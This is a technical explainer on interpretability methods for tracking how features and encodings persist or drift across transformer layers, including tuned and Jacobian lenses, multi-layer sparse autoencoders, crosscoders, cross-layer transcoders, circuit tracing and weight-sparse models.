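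It is only a hint, because a correction can improve the prediction in two other ways. One is through the offset $b_\ell$, which adds the same vector for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that without this offset, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens had learned which tokens are likely in general, so its correction there doesn't show whether any direction had moved.

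The matrix $W_\ell$ can also predict what later layers will compute. For example, if the stream holds "Mars" and a later layer will look up its colour, mapping the "Mars" direction to the "red" direction improves the prediction, even though neither word's encoding has changed. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens did output "red" from layer 38 onward and mostly missed the intermediate step.

A small correction by the tuned lens doesn't prove that the encoding is stable either. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that weight decay during training pulls the lens's whole map towards the identity. The lens therefore corrects a drifting direction only if doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh this pull.

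### A turning direction and its old readers

It's easier to measure drift directly when we can name the variable. We collect two groups of texts that differ in that variable, subtract one group's average stream from the other's at each layer, and take the cosine between the differences at two layers. This works for concepts that have no single word, such as credibility or moral valence.

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) used such differences to follow seven concepts through 35 models. The concepts became separable over stretches of several layers, often with more than one peak. Henry's companion paper reports that the separating direction keeps rotating within a stretch before it settles. This is the work of one independent researcher, and its second version retracts some claims of the first.

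A rotating difference doesn't mean that earlier readers stop working. Suppose layer 5 responds to the variable by adding $(1,0)$, and layer 9 responds to it by adding $(0,1)$. The difference between the groups is $(1,0)$ before layer 9 and $(1,1)$ after it, so it has turned by 45 degrees. Before normalisation:

| Read direction | Reading before layer 9 | Reading after layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
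| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |

The reader along $(1,0)$ is unaffected, because no later layer removed what layer 5 wrote. The other two readers depend on layer 9's contribution, so they will respond weakly or not at all if we copy a vector from layer 6 into layer 12, or if the variable arrives by a route that bypasses layer 9. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for readers that learned the later encoding but receive the earlier one.

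### One dictionary for every layer

Measuring differences requires choosing the variables in advance, but Lawson and colleagues looked for persistent directions without doing so. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each of the autoencoder's features, which they call latents, therefore has one direction for all layers. If a layer writes a signal and the stream carries it unchanged to later layers, the same latent should switch on and stay on.

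Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On any single token, though, a latent was often active at only one layer, and which layer it was varied from token to token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned a latent's activity $h_j$ on a token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

If a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, the variance of the layer where it fires is 0 within each token but 6.25 across the two. In the models studied, this variance was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within a single token.

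A latent can switch off while its signal is still in the stream, so this need not contradict the picture of a stream that preserves what layers write. The autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each vector, 32 in the main experiments. A latent that ranks 30th at layer 5 will drop out at layer 6 if three stronger ones appear, even if the signal along its own direction is unchanged. Dilution has the same effect because the autoencoder rescales each vector before encoding it. Latents persisted more in larger models, where the streams at neighbouring layers are also more alike.

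If drift caused latents to switch off, correcting for it should keep them on longer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing each layer's vector through its tuned-lens map before the autoencoder and reversing the map afterwards. The pattern hardly changed, which suggests that the kind of drift a tuned lens corrects is not the cause. But a tuned lens corrects only what helps to predict the next token, so other directions may still have moved.

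The dictionary left about 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, but 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. A signal in the unexplained part could persist through every layer without appearing in any latent.

### Letting each feature change direction

A crosscoder is a dictionary that covers several layers but allows a feature a different direction in each. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It computes one set of feature activities from all layers together and then reconstructs every layer from that set:

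$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_\ell$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

Here $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and its length measures how strongly the feature appears there. The penalty adds up these lengths. One feature with length 1 in each of twelve layers adds 12 to the penalty, the same as twelve separate single-layer features of length 1, so merging them doesn't lower the penalty. Training still encourages merging because the crosscoder has a limited number of features, and using one feature for all twelve layers frees the other eleven.

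Lindsey and colleagues found that many features persist across layers while their directions drift. This could help explain why the single dictionary's latents are short-lived, since it needs a new latent whenever a direction has turned too far. But a crosscoder can't show that a variable was present at every layer on a particular token. It gives each feature one activation per token and a direction of fixed length at each layer. If a feature is usually strong in layers 5 to 12, the crosscoder therefore reconstructs it in all of those layers, even when it is missing from one of them on that token.

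The finding also leaves open how a persistent feature forms. Suppose a feature grows stronger from layer 5 to layer 8. Layer 5 may have formed it completely, with layers 6 to 8 only amplifying it. Or all four layers may have built it jointly, each using different evidence and none sufficient alone. Researchers call the second case cross-layer superposition. The crosscoder's activations and directions can look the same in both cases.

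An intervention like the one Janiak and colleagues used on erasing heads can tell them apart. We subtract layer 5's contribution from the inputs of layers 6 to 8 and change nothing else. If they only amplify, they should stop writing along the feature's directions. If they work from other evidence, they should continue. A neuron that needs both would also stop, because its reading no longer reaches its threshold. So we also run the opposite test, which keeps layer 5's contribution and replaces the rest of the input with that from an unrelated text. Only an amplifier should continue then. (Cross-layer transcoders, which predict what the MLPs write rather than what the stream contains, approach the same problem from the side of the computation.)

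### Matching features and switching them off

Many models already have a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2025), matched the features of two such dictionaries without running the model. They looked for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\|d^A_i - d^B_{\pi(i)}\big\|^2$$

where $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$ are the write directions of feature $i$ in the two dictionaries. They first scaled each direction by the threshold at which the feature switches on, so that the match takes typical strength into account as well as direction. From the middle layers upward, a large fraction of features had a close match with a similar meaning in the layer before. When they skipped a layer and used the pairing to translate the previous layer's features into those of the next, the model's performance fell only slightly.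 (Swapping whole layers is a harsher test and also depends on what each layer computes.)

Pairing features this way gives every feature a partner, even one the layer has just created. *Analyze Feature Flow*, by Laptev and colleagues (2025), therefore compares each feature with one in the previous layer's residual stream, one in the MLP's output and one in the attention output. Repeating the comparison backwards, layer by layer, traces a feature's history. One layer-24 feature for particle physics goes back to about layer 7, where it related more to experiments and measurements than to theory.

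Laptev and colleagues then tested the matches by removing the supposed predecessor from the stream and measuring how much the later feature's activation dropped. This is stronger evidence than cosine similarity, but removing a predecessor with strength $a$ and direction $d$ lowers a reading along $r$ by $a\,(r\cdot d)$ through the skip connection alone. Comparing the measured drop with this number shows whether the layers in between contributed anything. The test doesn't show that any component of the model reads the feature, because a sparse autoencoder's encoder, which isn't part of the model, takes the later reading.

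### Matched write directions with a reader that fails

Feature matching usually compares the directions that a dictionary writes, which doesn't test whether its readers would work elsewhere. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found a case where these two tests give different answers. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m models that differed only in their random seed, and on a two-layer toy model. At the middle sites, 98% of features had a partner in the other seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and in Pythia-70m the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

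When McCann applied one seed's dictionary to another seed's activations, the reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation $R$ between the two models' activations on a single batch of text. After this rotation, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as it did on its own model, with a gap of at most 0.025.

The fitted rotations look random. For any rotation in $d$ dimensions,

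$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

and the trace of a random one is close to zero. The distance from the identity should therefore be about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, and McCann's rotations match this to 0.1%.

But then it is puzzling that the decoders match, because if the second model's activations have rotated at random, the directions its dictionary has to reproduce should have rotated too. Both dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and barely moved. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures, even though their directions were held near their random starting values. A high cosine between decoders may therefore be weak evidence that the two models use the same encoding.

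McCann compared models, not layers. The skip connections leave no reason to expect a random rotation between two layers of one model, but the exchange test is still worth copying:

1. Train a dictionary or a simple classifier at layer 8, and apply it unchanged at layer 20 after rescaling the stream to the length it had at layer 8.
2. If it fails, fit a rotation between the two layers on one batch of text and try again on different text.

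Success at step 1 shows that a layer-8 reader would still work at layer 20. If only step 2 succeeds, layer 20 contains the information in different directions, so a reader of the old directions would fail.

### Finding directions for words the model could say

None of these tests shows that the model's own components read the same encoding in many layers. The most extensive evidence on this comes from the Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues. They asked how a small change in the stream at one layer affects what the model goes on to say, and averaged the answer over many texts:

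$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average is over source positions $t$, positions $t' \ge t$, and a thousand text samples of 128 tokens. Each row of $W_U\bar{J}_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ for one token of the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the row for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at the current position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case $\bar{J}_\ell = I$, which includes the skip connections but ignores everything later layers do.

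There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together typically span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the shared part, which they call the J-space, as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few of the directions, usually up to 25, with positive weights. This set is not a subspace in the usual sense, and it accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the stream.

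### The layers over which the directions hold

The J-space had meaningful contents from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that range, the readings were mostly noise. Within it, they concentrated on a few words, and the same word often ranked first across neighbouring tokens. Above it, they switched to the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues compared layers by measuring how similar each pair of word directions is within a layer, then checking whether the pattern of similarities matches in another layer. The patterns matched across the middle band of layers. The directions themselves could still differ between layers, because rotating all of them together leaves every pairwise similarity unchanged.

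The logit lens gives each word the same direction at every layer, so it can serve as a fixed reference. The average cosine between a word's Jacobian-lens direction and its logit-lens direction rose from near zero at the start of the band to around 0.7 about 20 points higher, and approached 1 at the end of the model. A rise in cosine from zero to 0.7 means the angle shrank from 90 degrees to about 45, so the Jacobian-lens direction must have turned by at least about 45 degrees. A typical word's direction therefore changes even within the band, and it changes most at the bottom.

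An experiment that doesn't use the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, using sixteen pairs and forty sentences. In early layers, the stream moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and jumped to the other when the proportions crossed a threshold.

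### What happened when researchers swapped concepts

The main intervention swaps the amounts of two words in the stream. If the stream contains 3 units along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along the "ant" direction, the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity (the unspoken result of the first lookup) produced the answer that fits the new entity in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

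The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The bridge-entity swap took effect about 17 points of depth earlier, which a hidden copy of the answer wouldn't explain.

A larger worry is that the lens picks its directions by their effect on what the model says, so some effect is guaranteed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second set of directions from average activations on texts that imply the same entity, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. On 90 questions:

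| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the average inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

Only about 10–15% of the variance of these directions lay inside the J-space. The last row suggests that the part outside had most of its effect because later layers read it and wrote the entity into the J-space again.

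Another test checked whether different readers can use the same vector. The researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present along its lens direction.

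Here the user typed the country, whereas in the two-hop questions the model had to infer the entity. Lens directions worked for both, which suggests that inferred and typed countries have at least partly the same encoding in this band. A more direct test would measure a country's vector on one kind of prompt and insert it while the model processes the other kind.

### One variable in two encodings

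Swaps that have no effect are just as informative. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To continue the text, the model must therefore get the language from somewhere else in the stream.

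Line lengths showed a similar difference. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its own lines, although line breaks also depend on the count. The model therefore holds the count in an encoding that the line-breaking components read, and writes it as a number word only when a question calls for one. A test that finds the count at two layers could be detecting either encoding.

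The encoding can also differ within one layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that a model stores a person's name or traits in one encoding while the text is discussing that person and in another when the text is no longer discussing them. Only the first encoding was available for answering explicit questions.

### Are the weights built around this encoding?

If many components read the J-space, their weights should amplify its directions more than random ones. In the middle of the band, the next MLP amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the write directions of single neurons about as much as random ones. Some of this difference follows from the method, because averaging the effects of later layers favours directions that those layers amplify.

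The result for attention heads is harder to explain that way. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the band that most strongly and faithfully copy lens directions from one token to another. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. But the model's success rate fell from 54% to 9% in a test where it had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted earlier in the text. Switching off the random heads did not lower that rate.

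The method misses concepts that take several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change an answer about the composer's nationality. Swapping directions built by averaging the activations before the whole word did change the answer, so the model has a usable encoding for such names that the original lens doesn't detect.

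Encodings are harder to check in the lower third of the model. The lens may find nothing there because those layers hold no concepts in a form the model could put into words, or because a single averaged matrix is too crude to describe everything that happens between them and the output. So if the writer is at layer 20 and the reader at layer 50, an empty reading at layer 20 doesn't show that the two use different encodings. We can still use the exchange test and a patch into the reader's own input there, since neither depends on the output vocabulary.

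## Tracing a computation through several layers with learned features

Each test so far examined one connection or one variable. A whole computation can involve hundreds of components, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers draw such a computation as a graph. They replace the neurons with learned features and calculate how strongly each feature influences every later one on a single prompt. They apply the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

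### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all the MLPs in the model together. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell)$$

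where JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves its input unchanged above it. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up the writes of all features from layers 1 to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k$$

A feature therefore has one read direction but a separate write direction for each MLP it contributes to. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on active features:

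$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh(c\,\|w_i\|\,a_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the single long vector made by joining all the write directions of feature $i$.

If we replace every MLP's output with these predictions and leave the attention heads unchanged, we get the replacement model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's top next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

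### From the replacement model to a graph

Half the time, then, the replacement model gives a different answer from the one we want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream. They then hold these fixed.
2. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. These differences are called error nodes.

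The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly by construction, however bad the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

After step 1, the only non-linear operations left are the features' own thresholds. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on the input to a later feature $t$ is then a single number, the edge between them:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} r_t^\top J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, w_s^\ell$$

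Here $w_s^\ell$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activity, $r_t$ is the read direction of $t$, and $J$ is the fixed linear map from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, including the skip connections and every route through attention heads. If $s$ has activity 2 and writes at two layers, and these writes have overlaps of 0.3 and 0.1 with $r_t$ after passing through $J$, the edge is $2\times(0.3+0.1)=0.8$. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so we can see which earlier features pushed it over its threshold.

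The 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions. Those features then lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what attention heads move but not why they attend where they do. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text, a model can use the induction circuit to complete a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show the match between the two "Aunts". Tracing connections through queries or keys still requires the methods that start from a head's attention score. A 2025 extension by Kamath and colleagues attributes attention scores to pairs of features, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable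 circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) says that the result is rarely a simple circuit, because the computation is spread over many heads.

The other gap is error nodes, where a trace stops because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal.

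### Pruning the graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target. If $S$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I-S)^{-1} - I$$

If one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 50% of the input to the output, the first has a 30% influence on the output through that path. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Because these percentages ignore whether an input is positive or negative, two strong paths that cancel each other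 both survive pruning.

The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and we test it by changing features in that model. Adding a feature's write at every layer would count some of its effect twice, because the write at layer 2 may already cause part of the write at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after that range respond.

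If the graph contains a path from A to B to C, suppressing A will almost always reduce B, because the intervention uses the same linear weights as the edge. The effect on C is more informative. On "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though, while 6 + 6 would predict 92. Such tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

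### Seven steps that become one

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. Each one mainly keeps the signal strong for the next. Such chains are expected in a residual stream that grows with depth, because a signal that is not renewed becomes weaker relative to the rest of the stream. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features that read at layer 1 and write directly to the later MLPs.

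The cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph is easier to read, and one missing link can't interrupt a trace through it. In one pair of graphs for a question about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

But some of the lost steps do more than repeat earlier ones. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it misdescribes the original model if that model works the same way.

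Such mergers reduce the training penalty, but not the crosscoder's. Suppose seven features each have activity 1 and a write of length 1. Their total penalty is $7\tanh(c)$. One feature that makes all seven writes has a joined write vector of length $\sqrt7$, so its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt7\,c)$. This is between 14% and 38% of the total for the separate features, depending on $c$.

A cross-layer transcoder can also use one feature for two different steps. Suppose layer 1 computes $h$ from the input and layer 2 computes $y$ from $h$. If $h$ and $y$ always occur together, a single layer-1 feature can write both. This feature reconstructs the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but the resulting graph has no edge from $h$ to $y$, so it wrongly implies that $y$ would survive if we removed $h$ before layer 2. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this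 failure in a Boolean model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. In real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour, though this evidence is preliminary.

For questions like the one about Machu Picchu, a merged feature could make the model appear to go straight from the ruin to the currency, even if it retrieved Peru first. It is safest to draw the graph with both kinds of transcoder. If an intermediate step appears in only one graph, we can test it by removing what that step writes from the later layer's input, as in path patching, and letting the layer compute normally.

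### How faithful is the replacement?

Ameisen and colleagues published several measures, most of them for the 18-layer model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top next token when the transcoder replaces every MLP | 50% |
| Normalised reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Normalised reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
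| Agreement in the response to a perturbation, one layer later | cosine about 0.8, normalised squared error about 0.4 |

The last row reports the most direct test of mechanism. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared how the two streams shifted. The shifts agreed fairly well one layer later, but the differences compounded with every further layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs better, but their responses to perturbations matched the original's slightly less well. A graph is therefore a worse guide to computations that run through most of the model, where we most need one, than to those that span two or three layers.

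Per-layer transcoders did about as well on this test, so avoiding merged features doesn't solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders also leave more unexplained. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with the per-layer ones. The rest came from error nodes.

The computing time needed limits who can repeat this work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. With open libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), others at least don't have to write the code.

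### A circuit written in coordinates

Another way to get a readable circuit is to train a model that needs no replacement. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each component can then read from or write to only a few of the stream's coordinates.

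Individual coordinates of the stream are meaningful in a model with sparse matrices, unlike in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would fill those matrices with non-zero entries. We can therefore see which components are connected by checking which ones use the same coordinate.

The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has two steps:

| Component | Reads | Writes |
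|---|---|---|
| First neuron, layer-0 MLP | Embedding of the opening token | Coordinate 985: positive for either kind of quote |
| Second neuron, layer-0 MLP | Embedding of the opening token | Coordinate 460: positive for a double quote, negative for a single one |
| Head 82, layer 10 | 985 through its keys, 460 through its values | The prediction of the matching closing quote |

The head's query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the position where coordinate 985 is large, which is the opening quote. It copies the value of coordinate 460 from there, and the sign of that value determines which of the two closing quotes the model predicts. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons, its query-key channel and its value channel have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit from the weights alone.

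A second circuit, from another model, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711.
2. Head 125 in layer 2 reads these through one value channel. It attends about equally to every position, so it writes the average of the bracket signal over the context to coordinate 1249.
3. Head 80 in layer 4 reads 1249 through its query. A learned constant in its softmax absorbs the attention unless the query is large enough. The head therefore writes to coordinate 1079, which promotes the double closing bracket, only for nested lists.

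Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. In a list of 8 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.125 and two give 0.25. But two among 32 tokens give only 0.06, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count in a similar way.

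Layer 3 also writes to coordinate 1249. As with the persistent features discussed earlier, it might be amplifying layer 2's signal or adding its own evidence. Removing layer 3's write raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's write (plus a constant) raised the loss by only 0.0007, so layer 3 mostly amplifies layer 2's signal. Gao and colleagues then left layer 3 out of the circuit and scaled up layer 2's write to compensate. Their simplified diagram therefore also omits a step, but in this case they tested what the step does before removing it.

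### Sparse models and ordinary ones

At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

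Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their streams at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type coordinate and translated the change into the dense model's stream, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but the dense model had only four layers.

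The method for extracting the circuits is more open to criticism. Gao and colleagues hold as many nodes as possible at their average values while keeping performance on the task. As a check, they removed only the circuit from the full model, which badly damaged performance. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but showed that this kind of search can find circuits that the full model doesn't use. For example, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's with over 95% accuracy, even though no model would learn this task from ordinary text.

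Drori also searched for circuits that choose between "him" and "her", using only prompts whose two names differed in gender. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. The circuits probably relied on a shortcut, such as choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which may have worsened the results. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. A comment on the post suggested removing many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit would fail if it worked only because the errors from one particular removal cancel out.

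### Does the same circuit appear on the next prompt?

A circuit can pass an ablation test and still describe poorly how a model does a task. It might differ from one example to the next, or consist of parts that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name copying, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

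For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and again with single MLP neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both of which avoid patching every part separately.

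| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were thus consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 parts, and 14 of these were whole MLPs, which probably do general work that any task requires. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. Both kinds of circuit had exceptions. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit of heads and MLPs removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks, while ablating the neuron circuit for name copying didn't affect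 name copying.

Li and Subramani found that changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP each found a circuit of attention heads and MLPs for the same task, but only 23% of the parts in either circuit were in both. For two different tasks under EAP-IG, the figure was 56%. A large overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model solves them in the same way, unless circuits for unrelated tasks overlap less.

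Learned features may not solve the problem. Li and Subramani found that in Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They didn't test cross-layer transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues report something similar for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group similar features by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but makes it harder to check whether two prompts share a mechanism.

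One graph and a successful ablation aren't enough to show that a traced circuit is the mechanism for a task. The circuit should also predict what happens on new prompts, as the bracket circuit did, and ablating it should harm its own task more than ablating an unrelated task's circuit does. Low overlap between the neurons or features found on two prompts doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because different neurons can write the same signal along the same direction, and a later component would respond to them in the same way. It is more informative to check whether the same direction carries the variable on both prompts and whether the same later component reads it.

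## Testing whether layers depend on one another

A traced circuit shows layers working together on particular prompts, but not how much the layers of the whole model depend on one another. Researchers have two broad accounts of what a stack of layers does. In the refinement account, the stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and each layer improves it a little, mostly without needing what the previous layers added. In the stepwise account, some layers compute results that later layers need, as when one layer looks up Peru and a later one looks up Peru's currency. Removing or reordering a few layers should do little harm under the refinement account, but often severe harm under the stepwise account. A model could also have some layers that refine the estimate and others that compute results for later layers.

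### What one layer changes in the next

Let $h$ be the stream that enters two consecutive layers, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be what each layer adds to it, attention and MLP together. After both layers, the stream is

$$h + g_1(h) + g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big)$$

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure dependence as the change that layer 1 causes in what layer 2 writes:

$$\delta_{12} = g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h)$$

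Suppose the stream is a single number, with $h=1$, $g_1(h)=2$ and $g_2(x)=\max(0,\,x-2)$. With layer 1 in place, layer 2 receives 3 and writes 1. Without it, layer 2 receives 1 and writes 0. So $\delta_{12}=1$, and everything layer 2 writes depends on layer 1.

We can describe the usual experiments on layers in the same terms. In this table, $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for what each layer writes when it receives $h$ itself:

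| Experiment | Stream afterwards | Change from the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | $h+g_1+g_2+\delta_{12}$ | none |
| Skip layer 1 | $h+g_2$ | $-g_1-\delta_{12}$ |
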